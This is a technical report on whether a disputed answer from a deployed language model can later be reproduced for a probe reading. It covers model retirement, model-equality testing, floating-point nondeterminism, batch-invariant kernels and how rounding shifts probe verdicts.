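A retired model no longer accepts requests from customers. If the developer still has the weights, the model is archived and the developer can run it again, but if every copy is gone, nobody can replay its answers. Commercial services normally return text and not activations, so even while a closed model is in service, the expert needs the developer or host to run the replay for an activation reading. Retirement doesn't change that, but it does stop outsiders from running their own tests on the model, such as asking the refund question again.

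The parties to a dispute may quickly lose access to the model. Suppose a customer disputes an answer that Claude Opus 4 gave in January 2026. Anthropic announced the model's retirement on April 14 and withdrew it on June 15, so by September an expert's request to Anthropic's API would return an error. Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform set their own retirement schedules for Claude models, and one of them may still run a model that Anthropic has withdrawn from its API.

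In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* also covers models deployed for significant internal use from then on, and applies for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic says that storing weights is cheap, but that it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, on January 5, 2026.

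Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights, but not the software that served the models at the time. For an Opus 3 answer from early September 2025, when the token-selection bug was probably active, the archive could supply the right model but not the faulty code. Anthropic also does not promise to run an archived model for a court or a customer, although it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

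OpenAI and Google make no comparable promise in their deprecation terms. Some OpenAI developers may be able to get dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so OpenAI must keep at least some weights past that date. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shutdown as when a model is "completely turned off". Users lose access at that point, but the definition leaves open whether Google deletes the weights.

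| Developer | Notice before retirement | What happens at retirement | Published commitment to keep weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail | For at least the company's lifetime |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | The standard API stops accepting requests | None in its deprecation terms |
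| Google | No fixed minimum | Google permanently deactivates the model | None in its deprecation terms |

These periods are not guaranteed. OpenAI's terms allow faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, and its schedule gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. Google blocks new access to a stable model one month before its retirement date, so an expert who had never used the model could be unable to get access while existing customers were still running it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models along with their base model. Unless the law requires a provider to keep more, the travel company's best protection is an early request that names the model, adapter and serving build it wants preserved.

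Anyone can archive an open-weight model, so its weights are unlikely to be lost entirely. The host's exact build is easier to lose. It may have included a quantized copy, a private adapter or a modified engine that existed nowhere else, and the host can discard these when it moves to a newer model. The expert would then have the published model, which might not be the same as the one that produced the disputed output.

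### Identifying a version from outside

Without the provider's help, outsiders can try to identify a model from its answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem: collect answers from a trusted copy of the model, collect answers to the same prompts from the service, and test whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The test uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In its squared form, it compares how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets:

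MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Suppose two answers from the same set agree at 80% of their positions on average, but an answer from A and one from B agree at 78%. The result is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.78 = 0.04. To find out whether 0.04 could be due to chance, the analyst can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large, the analyst reports a difference at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

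The measure of similarity affects how many answers the test needs. A measure that counts only identical answers can in principle detect any difference, but long answers rarely repeat word for word. Counting the positions at which two answers agree can miss some differences, yet *Model Equality Testing* favours such measures when samples are small. *AgentProv* (2026) avoids the problem of long answers by comparing which tool a model chooses from a few options. Its test statistic is the squared distance between two lists of frequencies. If the trusted model looks up the refund policy in 60% of cases, answers directly in 30% and calls a colleague in 10%, while the service's figures are 50%, 30% and 20%, the statistic is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02.

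Detecting small changes in a model can take many queries. If one version begins its answer with "Yes" 62% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, a standard calculation calls for about 265 answers from each to detect the difference in four out of five attempts, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the second version's figure is 60%, the number rises to about 9,300 from each. Repeating the test daily would also produce about 18 false alarms a year on average, even if the model never changed.

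Newer methods are designed to get more information from each query. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for border inputs, prompts on which a tiny change to the model can greatly alter its output distribution. For example, a prompt might have two possible first words with almost equal logits. If one leads by 0.02, its probability is 50.5% at a temperature of 1 but 88% at a temperature of 0.01. A small update that reverses the lead lowers the 88% to 12%, which a handful of queries would reveal. In trials on models with known small changes, the method matched the accuracy of techniques that need log probabilities, and it cost one thirtieth as much as the next best test based on output text alone. However, testers cannot always lower the temperature. Anthropic rejects non-default sampling settings on Claude 4.7 and later models, and removes the parameters in the API version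 dated October 21, 2026.

Log probabilities show small changes more directly, when a service returns them. If the probability of "refundable" moves from 0.620 to 0.615, its log probability moves from −0.478 to −0.486, and a tester can detect this if it exceeds the normal variation between runs. Detecting the same change by counting how often the word appears would take about 150,000 answers from each version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, as well as pruned weights and added noise. However, only 23% of the endpoints it could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, returned log probabilities.

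Karvonen and colleagues summarise another test, by Zhu and colleagues, that compares ranks. For each prompt, the analyst takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a trusted local copy of the model, then uses the local model's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. The analyst needs a local copy, so the test works for open-weight models but not for a closed model that only its developer can run.

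None of these methods can show where the refund answer came from, because they test an endpoint's behavior over many queries. A test run now, eight months after the answer, samples the current endpoint, so it is useful only if someone collected answers at the time to compare against. Even tests run every day could miss a small rollout or a routing error like the one that initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

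The disputed answer is a single sample, and both versions could easily have produced it. Suppose the host was sending 95% of its requests to version A and 5% to version B, and that "refundable" had a probability of 0.62 under A and 0.55 under B. The word is 1.13 times as likely under A, which raises the chance that A wrote it only from 95% to about 95.5%. A longer answer can provide much stronger evidence because small differences multiply over hundreds of tokens, but the expert needs both versions' probabilities to calculate them, so someone must still have both sets of weights.

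### Can a related model stand in?

If the original weights are gone, a party may offer the model's successor instead, or a sibling fine-tuned from the same base. The successor is the weaker substitute. Its vectors may have a different length, and then the old probe cannot run on them. Even if the lengths match, the models were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect the number in a given position to mean the same thing in both. In the earlier three-number example, the vector (0.4, 1.0, −0.6) scored −1.0. If another model had the same values in the order (1.0, −0.6, 0.4), the old probe would give 2.3 and reverse the verdict, although the information was the same. A new probe could be trained on the successor, but it would only measure the successor and not the model that gave the disputed answer.

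A fine-tuned sibling starts from the same weights as the original, so its vectors are more likely to be comparable. If fine-tuning changes the activation by d, the probe's score changes by w · d, as with steering. With the same probe weights, (2, −1, 0.5), a change of (0.1, −0.6, 0.6) adds 1.1 and moves the score from −1.0 to 0.1, which reverses the verdict. A larger change of (0.5, 1.0, 0) adds nothing, because its effects on the score cancel out. The expert therefore cannot judge a sibling by how little training separates it from the original, or even by how close its activations are overall. The score depends only on the change along w, and measuring that change for the refund answer requires the original model.

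Little direct evidence shows how well truthfulness probes transfer between versions of a model. In the closest study, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a lying model with an honest one and found that training can greatly change the internal state behind the same kind of statement. But they had trained those models to differ in exactly this way, and a routine update might have a much smaller effect.

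A useful transfer experiment would run the same labelled conversations, as identical token ids, through two surviving versions of a model and apply one probe with a fixed threshold to both. It should report how many individual verdicts change, because the AUC can stay the same even when they do. For example, if fine-tuning added 1.1 to every score, the ranking of the examples, and therefore the AUC, would not change. But with a threshold of 0, every example that had scored between −1.1 and 0 would switch from "not represented as true" to "represented as true". The result would apply only to the two versions tested. For a lost model, an expert could at best test several surviving related models and report how often their verdicts agree. This would give a rough idea of the risk, but it would not show what the original model represented when it wrote "refundable".

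## Why does the same model compute slightly different numbers each time?

Even if the host still has the exact weights and token ids for the refund conversation, a replay will probably match the original only to within rounding error. These errors vary between runs because GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store activations as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The effect is easiest to see in a decimal version that keeps three digits. Let a = 1.00, b = 0.004 and c = 0.004. If the computer adds a and b first, the exact sum of 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding c then has no effect either:

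(a + b) + c = 1.00

If it adds the two small numbers first, their sum is large enough to change the last digit:

a + (b + c) = 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.01

The exact answer is 1.008, so the second result is closer, but the computer has followed its rounding rules correctly both times.

The same thing happens in the binary formats that models use. Many services run models in BF16, a 16-bit format whose smallest step just above 1 is about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, the total is 1.0078 if the computer adds the two small numbers first, but exactly 1 if it adds 0.0016 to 1.0 first. In the 32-bit format FP32, whose steps are about 65,000 times finer, both orders give the same total. But even in FP32, the total of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 differs in the last bits depending on the order.

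In Llama-3.3-70B, whose vectors have 8,192 numbers, a single entry of a matrix product can be the sum of 8,192 terms. Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), added the same eight numbers in random order 10,000 times and got 102 different totals. Many GPU kernels reduce the rounding error by keeping their running totals in FP32 (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, 2026). But the final total is usually rounded to 16 bits before the next step, and a tiny difference can then decide whether it rounds up or down.

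### How a kernel divides a sum

Serving engines process many customers' requests together in a batch, and requests join and leave the batch between tokens. GPU kernels divide the work among the GPU's many cores in whatever way keeps them busy at the current batch size.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CORUN* with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two cores. If the batch has only one row, the kernel gives half of it to each core, which produces (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each core can take whole rows and add them from left to right, which produces ((a + b) + c) + d. With a = 1.00 and the other three numbers at 0.004, three-digit arithmetic gives 1.01 when the row is divided and 1.00 when the same row is kept whole.

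Normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before the next operation, is the simplest real example. A common version called RMSNorm computes

output(i) = weight(i) × x(i) / √(mean of all x²)

The mean requires a sum over the whole vector. In a large batch, the kernel can give each core one or more complete vectors. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel may split each vector across several cores and combine their partial sums, which changes the order of addition.

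In matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the output into tiles and normally computes each tile on one core. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 1,024 × 1,024 output divided into 128 × 128 tiles has 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU. A split-K kernel uses more cores by dividing each sum of K terms among them. At small batch sizes, the software may also switch to a different matrix instruction, which has its own internal order of addition.

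He demonstrated the effect by multiplying one row by a matrix, then multiplying a batch of 2,048 rows that included the same row. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. This shows that the result for one row can depend on how many other rows are present. The size of the gap is a poor guide to differences in real activations, because the matrix entries ranged from −1,000 to 1,000 and each output summed 4,096 products.

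Attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens in a conversation. During decode, each request has only one new token, so a small batch leaves the GPU little work to do in parallel. A split-KV kernel therefore divides the earlier tokens among the GPU's cores. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it might use four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and two groups of 500 when it is busy.

A kernel that avoids all of these effects is batch-invariant. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines this as giving a particular input the same output, bit for bit, regardless of the batch's size, its other contents or the input's position in it. The definition assumes that the hardware and software stay the same. In Zhao and colleagues' notation, F_n(X) is the set of outputs for a batch X of n inputs, and the kernel is batch-invariant if

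x_i = x′_j implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X′)_j for all n, m, i and j

Most standard kernels have a weaker property called position invariance, which means that an input gets the same output wherever it sits in the batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that common kernels for matrix multiplication and normalisation have this property. Other customers' words therefore don't normally affect the rounding in the refund answer, but the number of tokens being processed alongside it does. Split-KV attention is an exception, because how it groups one customer's tokens can depend on the lengths of the other conversations.

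### Server load and the 1,000 completions

Thinking Machines Lab argues that concurrency, which engineers often blame for these differences, is not normally the cause. GPU cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, so if a kernel adds each core's result to a shared total as soon as it arrives, the order of addition varies at random. The lab accepts that some kernels do this, but says that a language model's forward pass, the computation from tokens to logits, normally uses only kernels that combine partial sums in a fixed order. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was bitwise identical.

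On this account, a server that receives the same batches again will compute exactly the same numbers. Customers still see variation because the server's load keeps changing, which changes the batch size and therefore the order of addition. The same would happen on other kinds of chip. In a passage that He quotes as an example of the concurrency explanation, Yuan and colleagues attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling. Rounding is the underlying cause in both accounts, and Yuan and colleagues' measurements don't depend on which account is right because they changed the batch size and hardware deliberately.

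The disagreement matters to the expert in the refund case because no log could help recover the order of addition if random timing determined it. If batch size determines the order, the host could in principle record the batch's shape at every step and pad a later replay to match, without keeping other customers' text. The log would also need the lengths of the other conversations, for split-KV attention, and the points where the engine divided a long prompt. A host that didn't record these details at the time cannot recreate them eight months later.

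Horace He measured the effect on text in the Qwen3-235B test that Karvonen and colleagues cite. He generated 1,000 completions of 1,000 tokens each from the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, which means always taking the most probable token. There were 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were the same.

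Those 102 matching tokens show why matching text is not enough to conclude that activations match. Rounding differences can be present from the start without changing the text until two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. The refund answer has fewer than ten tokens, so the model might have written the same sentence at many different batch sizes with slightly different activations each time.

He measured how much batch invariance slows inference on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using one GPU and 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, and the first batch-invariant version took 55. A version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than standard vLLM.

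Load can also change benchmark answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0 on SGLang, another open-source serving engine, at three levels of load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Qwen's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the average score would have hidden most of these changes.

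### How precision affects the differences

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, one for each combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They always took the most probable token, so any change in an answer came from the numerical differences.

The largest effect was on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, or nearly three problems. It was 5.74 points in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, and zero in FP32. The two models that did not write long reasoning varied by less than 2 points in BF16.

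The same reasoning model diverged on over 90% of the examples in MATH500, another set of maths problems, when it ran in BF16, but on only 2.2% in FP32. In one BF16 example, one configuration gave "know" a 49.75% probability of being the next word and "have" 43.91%. Another configuration gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, and the model wrote "have" instead.

A replay holds the tokens fixed, so how much the probabilities vary while the tokens still match is a better guide to its error. Yuan and colleagues found that the probability of the leading token varied much more in BF16 than in FP16, and hardly at all in FP32. It tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two. It also varied more with smaller batches than with larger ones, and slightly more on A100s than on L40S GPUs.

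FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. LayerCast, an alternative from Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of examples diverged. An expert could use it to produce replays that closely agree with one another. But if the service ran the model in BF16 when it answered the customer, the original activations include BF16 rounding errors that LayerCast would not reproduce.

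### The number and type of GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs through tensor parallelism, which divides each weight matrix between them. Some matrices divide so that each GPU produces separate entries of the output, which does not affect the order of addition. Others divide along the sum itself. In that case, with C GPUs, each GPU multiplies its share of the inputs by its share of the weights, and the system adds the partial results:

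XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

For example, one GPU might add 8,192 products in a single sequence, while four GPUs would add 2,048 each and then combine the four totals. Zhang and colleagues show that this split happens in the last matrix multiplication of both attention and the MLP. The results go directly into the residual stream, where most probes take their readings.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on AIME problems with one, two, four and eight GPUs, using three batch sizes for each. They sampled with fixed random seeds, so random draws could not explain differences between answers. The 12 configurations gave 12 different answers to every problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87. With these kernels, changing the batch size no longer changed the answer on one or two GPUs, but the one-GPU answers still differed from the two-GPU answers.

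The probabilities of the five most likely tokens also changed across the study's four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The largest gap at each position averaged between 0.007 and 0.031 with standard BF16 kernels. If the refund assistant behaved similarly, a replay in a different configuration might give "refundable" a probability of 0.60 or 0.64 instead of 0.62.

Data parallelism, which gives each GPU a full copy of the model and a share of the requests, has the same effect as changing the batch size. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, and Zhang and colleagues report that it does not affect the result. The expert therefore needs to know the type of parallelism the host used as well as the number of GPUs.

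A different type of GPU may use different matrix instructions, and a new engine version may choose different kernels for the same batch. Thinking Machines Lab warns that even if a calculation repeats exactly on one machine, its result can change with a different GPU or a different version of PyTorch, the software library used to run it. Replay therefore works best with the original type of GPU and the archived engine. If that GPU is no longer available, emulation may eventually help. Xin and colleagues cite Hawkeye, a tool that reproduces GPU matrix multiplication on a CPU.

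### Computing in one pass what the service computed in steps

Even on the original server with the original software, a replay normally computes the vector at "is" during prefill, whereas the service computed it during decode. The kernels may group the same operations differently in the two phases.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel processes the two sets separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, with one block in each set partly full. If it processes all 128 tokens together, it needs four full blocks. The block boundaries fall in different places, so the order of addition changes.

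When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, a serving engine first writes answers, and a trainer then recomputes the log probability of every token. Using Llama-3.1-8B and standard software, Xin and colleagues found that only 1.0–47.7% of the recomputed log probabilities matched the originals bit for bit, depending on the training step. The trainer used a different software library from the serving engine, so the difference between prefill and decode was not the only cause.

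The KV cache can introduce another difference. The travel company's assistant uses the same instructions for every customer, so the engine may have reused keys and values that it computed for an earlier customer. They would carry the rounding errors from that customer's batch. How much of a prompt comes from the cache also affects how the engine divides the work, so Xin and colleagues vary it in their tests of batch invariance.

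Speculative decoding also changes the steps. A small draft model proposes tokens, typically two to eight according to Gond and colleagues, and the main model checks them together. If the refund service used this method, it may have computed the vector at "is" in the same pass as the vectors at "booking" and "fee". The extra tokens in the pass can lead the engine to choose different kernels. A deployment record can show that speculative decoding was on, but the number of accepted tokens varies from step to step.

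### When rounding selects a different expert

In most layers, a small rounding error causes a small change in the result. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, a router scores many small networks, called experts, and sends each token only to those with the highest scores. A small rounding error can change which experts the router picks, which can change the result much more.

Suppose the router picks two experts per token, and the leading scores are 0.400 for expert 3, 0.201 for expert 5 and 0.200 for expert 7. If each expert's output is multiplied by its score, the layer computes

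0.400 × E₃(h) + 0.201 × E₅(h)

A different order of addition might raise expert 7's score to 0.202, and the layer would then compute

0.400 × E₃(h) + 0.202 × E₇(h)

The router's scores have hardly changed, but experts 5 and 7 have different weights and can produce very different vectors. Zhang and colleagues say this makes the mismatch between serving and training much more severe in mixture-of-experts models. In Xin and colleagues' load test, the mixture-of-experts model changed its answers more often than Llama-3.1-70B, although the two models differ in many other ways.

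Capacity limits can also change the result. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert can process in each batch, so that a popular expert doesn't slow everything down. If the limit is 64 and a token arrives 65th, the software might skip that expert or send the token to another one. The result then depends on which experts the other customers' tokens needed, and would even if computers could add without rounding. Batch-invariant kernels cannot correct this, because Xin and colleagues' guarantee applies only if each output is mathematically a function of that request's own input, and a shared capacity limit breaks that condition.

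Recording which experts processed each token solves both problems. Reinforcement-learning researchers adopted this technique, called routing replay, in 2025 because their trainers kept choosing different experts from the ones the serving engine had used. The trainer reuses the recorded choices instead of its own router's. The Miles framework's log of chosen experts makes the same replay possible for a disputed answer. If a token skipped an expert that was full, the record must show that too.

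The record is fairly small. A model with 48 such layers and 8 chosen experts per layer needs 384 ids per token, so at one byte per id, a 3,000-token conversation takes about 1.2 MB. Routing replay removes the sudden jumps between experts, but ordinary rounding differences remain in the scores that multiply the experts' outputs and in all the other activations.

### Making the computation repeatable

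Xin and colleagues write a request's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s the sampling seed and M the model. D is the deployment, including the engine and GPUs, T is a set of fixed kernel settings, and B is the state of the batch. A host can record M, D and T once for each deployment, but B changes constantly. Deterministic serving methods try to make the output the same for every B.

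Batch-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order. For attention, Thinking Machines Lab proposes splitting the earlier tokens into groups of a fixed size, so 1,000 tokens might form three groups of 256 and a last group of 232. The number of groups depends on the length of the conversation but not on the server's load.

The main open-source engines now offer batch invariance as an option. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, describes a feature that operators can turn on with one setting, though it is still in beta and may reduce performance. The feature also fixes the order in which values from different GPUs are added. The developers have tested it on many models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* announced a similar mode for SGLang and recommended it mainly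 for debugging and reproducibility.

Gond and colleagues measured a slowdown that might make a commercial service hesitate to offer deterministic decoding. They ran 11 requests together on SGLang, and normal decoding produced 931 tokens per second. When just one of the requests needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56% to about 415 tokens per second.

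Another approach, LLM-42, borrows its structure from speculative decoding. The engine first generates tokens with its normal fast kernels. It then replays a fixed number of recent tokens through the same model, in a batch of fixed shape so that the order of addition stays the same. The engine sends the customer the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests finish without any correction, and requests that do not need determinism skip the check.

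CoRun controls the batch's shape instead. It runs each prompt through prefill alone, then decodes in a batch that always has 256 places, filling any empty places with padding. Standard kernels can then repeat their results, apart from a few that CoRun replaces or restricts. This works well on a busy server, but the padding wastes computation on a quiet one. With only one active request and padding above 64 places, CoRun was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

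Detent notes that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result mainly by changing which kernel the engine selects. It finds the few values this selection depends on, fixes them, and tunes them in advance for the expected workload. Zhang and colleagues address differences caused by the number of GPUs with tree-based kernels, which combine numbers in the same pairs whether they are on one GPU or spread over eight.

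The published costs below come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Method | Reported cost or speed |
|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% slower on average for Qwen3-8B (LMSYS); 1.59–6.34 times the normal latency per output token for two larger models (Xin and colleagues) |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.83–10.3 times the normal latency per output token for the same two larger models (Xin and colleagues) |
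| Tree-based kernels with batch-invariant kernels | 22–63% more latency for Qwen3-8B on four GPUs (Zhang and colleagues) |
| LLM-42 | 15–20% more latency than Detent when 2% of requests need determinism, and 3.9–5.1 times as much when all do (Xin and colleagues) |
| CoRun | 15–324% more throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times the normal latency per output token (Xin and colleagues) |

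The highest figures for the engines' own modes come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Xin and colleagues also built Detent, so they had an interest in the comparison. But if their results hold up elsewhere, overhead would be a much weaker reason to avoid deterministic serving.

The methods also differ in whether a normal one-pass replay will match the original. Xin and colleagues used Detent to generate 512 answers on each of three models, and all of them matched bit for bit when the researchers scored the finished texts again. The vLLM developers test their mode for agreement between decode and prefill, but list one model for which they had to omit that test. LLM-42 and CoRun allow prefill and decode to add numbers in different orders. To match an answer from CoRun, the expert would need to run the prompt alone and then feed in the recorded answer one token at a time, in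 a batch padded to 256 places. LLM-42's repeatable activations come from the checking pass, because the fast pass that first proposed "refundable" used ordinary kernels.

A host still needs to preserve the deployment. Zhao and colleagues do not promise matching results across GPU types, kernel versions, number formats or tensor-parallel sizes. Detent's outputs match only within one deployment and one set of kernel settings, so a host that retuned it for new traffic would have to archive the old settings.

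### Repeatable now, but not eight months ago

Among large developers, DeepSeek comes closest to describing a fully repeatable system. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels designed to give bitwise reproducibility across training and inference. Zhao and colleagues write that the kernels are meant for debugging, stability analysis and reproducible post-training. These descriptions don't commit DeepSeek to using the kernels for every customer of its public service, and other companies that host the model can choose their own. Gond and colleagues write that deterministic inference is still used mostly for debugging and verification.

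The refund assistant's host could make future answers reproducible by turning on a batch-invariant mode, but this would not recover the activations behind the disputed answer. The service computed those activations by adding numbers in an order that depended on the batch, and the new kernels would use their own order.

Deterministic software can still help with the replay. Two experts with the same files, engine and type of GPU could obtain identical activations, which would rule out rounding as a reason for any disagreement between them. But getting the same result from 100 replays shows only that the replays match each other. The host's expert could truthfully report that every run was bitwise identical, and a court might wrongly conclude that the runs also matched what the model computed when it answered the customer.

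## Do those differences change what a probe reports?

Replaying the refund answer will probably produce activations that differ from the originals in their last digits, but this matters to the expert only if it changes the probe's verdict. The most direct evidence comes from Khatri's study, which compared probe verdicts between runs.

### 768 probes under changing conditions

Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in FP32, BF16 and FP16. The probes had to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri also ran the models on questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, but used these only to measure activations because they had no two-way label in this setup. After each input, the model generated 20 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Khatri saved the residual stream at four depths, from the third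 layer to the last, and at four positions: the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

The 768 probes were logistic regressions and small neural networks with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each probe on activations from batch size 4 in one number format, then applied it unchanged to activations from the other configurations. Any change in a probe's classification therefore came from differences in the activations.

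To measure the noise, Khatri divided the distance between two runs' vectors by the length of one of them:

relative distance = ‖h_a − h_b‖ / ‖h_a‖

In the earlier three-number example, the original vector was (0.4, 1.0, −0.6) and the replay returned (0.41, 0.99, −0.6), a relative distance of about 0.011. Khatri found similar distances in real models. When only the batch size changed in BF16, the median distance at the last prompt token was 0.013 for Llama, 0.010 for Qwen and 0.005 for Gemma. In FP16 it was about eight times smaller for Llama and Qwen, as expected, because FP16 has three more binary digits of precision (2³ = 8).

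Khatri excluded Gemma's FP16 runs because the activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold, and became invalid. An expert who picked FP16 for its greater precision could have the same problem with another model designed for BF16.

The noise hardly built up from layer to layer, with deeper layers typically only 1.6 times as noisy as the third. It also didn't grow with the difference in batch size. Runs with batches of 4 and 16 were no further apart than runs with batches of 4 and 8. Khatri concludes that each batch size gives an independent draw of rounding noise. If so, an expert who knew that the refund service had been processing about 12 requests would probably gain little by replaying with a batch of 12 instead of 4, unless the replay also matched the rest of the original computation.

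An FP32 replay is about as good as a BF16 one for this purpose. For Gemma, which Khatri ran on the same type of GPU throughout, FP32 and BF16 runs differed by a median of 0.0044, slightly less than the 0.0049 between two BF16 runs with different batch sizes. The expert can therefore use FP32 to get a repeatable central value, even though the original run contained BF16 rounding errors.

### How often the verdicts changed

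Khatri then formed 174 pairs of runs and compared the final-layer probes' verdicts on each example, which gave 488,070 comparisons at each position. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed, with a separate column for examples where both runs had generated the same tokens at every position Khatri checked.

| Position | All examples | Same tokens | Different tokens | Average change in accuracy |
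|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At the last prompt token, both runs had processed identical text, and only 0.076% of verdicts changed. At the later positions, nearly all the changes came from examples where the text had diverged. In BF16, changing the batch size led to different tokens in a quarter of examples by the 20th token. The probe was then classifying the model's state at a different word, following different text. Accuracy on diverged examples was about the same in both runs, so the new text was no harder to classify.

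Rounding affected the model's choice of tokens much more than it affected the probes' verdicts. In BF16, changing the batch size altered 0.14% of probe verdicts at the last prompt token, but it altered the first generated token in 2.1% of examples. A probe chooses between two answers and its score is usually far from the threshold, while the model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens and the top two are often nearly tied.

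The number format also mattered. In FP32, changing only the batch size altered none of the 201,960 verdicts that Khatri compared. In BF16, it altered 0.28% of verdicts (about one in 350) at the 20th token even where the generated text matched, compared with 0.04% in FP16. The 0.15% in the table averages all the formats, so 0.28% is the better starting point for a service that runs in BF16.

Most of these changes don't affect accuracy because they cancel out. Suppose a probe is right on 900 of 1,000 examples, and a new batch size makes 14 right verdicts wrong and 14 wrong ones right. Its accuracy is still 90%, but 28 verdicts have changed. Khatri found a similar balance at the 20th token, where 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points because the noise mainly affected examples near the threshold and left the ranking of the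 others almost intact. A provider could therefore correctly show that its probe is equally accurate on every server, even if the verdict on the refund answer depended on the server.

### From paired runs to a replay

Khatri's results suggest that replaying the recorded refund answer should change the probe's verdict about as often as in the matched-token runs, a few times in a thousand. Regenerating the answer could produce different text, and verdicts changed much more often when the text diverged. This is an inference, because both runs in each of Khatri's pairs generated their own text.

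A forced replay could change verdicts somewhat more often than the matched-token rate suggests. That column includes only examples where rounding did not change the text, and these may be easier than average. The first row of the table roughly indicates the size of this effect. At the last prompt token, where the text was still identical across runs, verdicts changed in 0.07% of the examples whose text later kept matching and 0.11% of those whose text later diverged. Differences between the service's software and the expert's, and the switch from decode to prefill, could add more noise.

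On the other hand, part of the matched-token rate may come from text that didn't match. Khatri could compare tokens at only four points, so two runs might have used different words between two points and then produced the same token at the next one.

The 12.9% figure could be far too low for regeneration. The correct label in Khatri's test depended only on the original review or message, so it stayed the same whatever the model wrote next, but a regenerated refund answer might make the opposite claim.

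The experiment also leaves out several conditions that a real case might involve:

- The probes detected sentiment and spam. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they work on harder examples and use thresholds that allow few false alarms.
- The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and none was a mixture-of-experts model, in which rounding can redirect a token.
- A batch of 16 is small for a commercial service. Larger or constantly changing batches, or a model split over several GPUs, may use other kernels.
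- Khatri did not test quantized weights.

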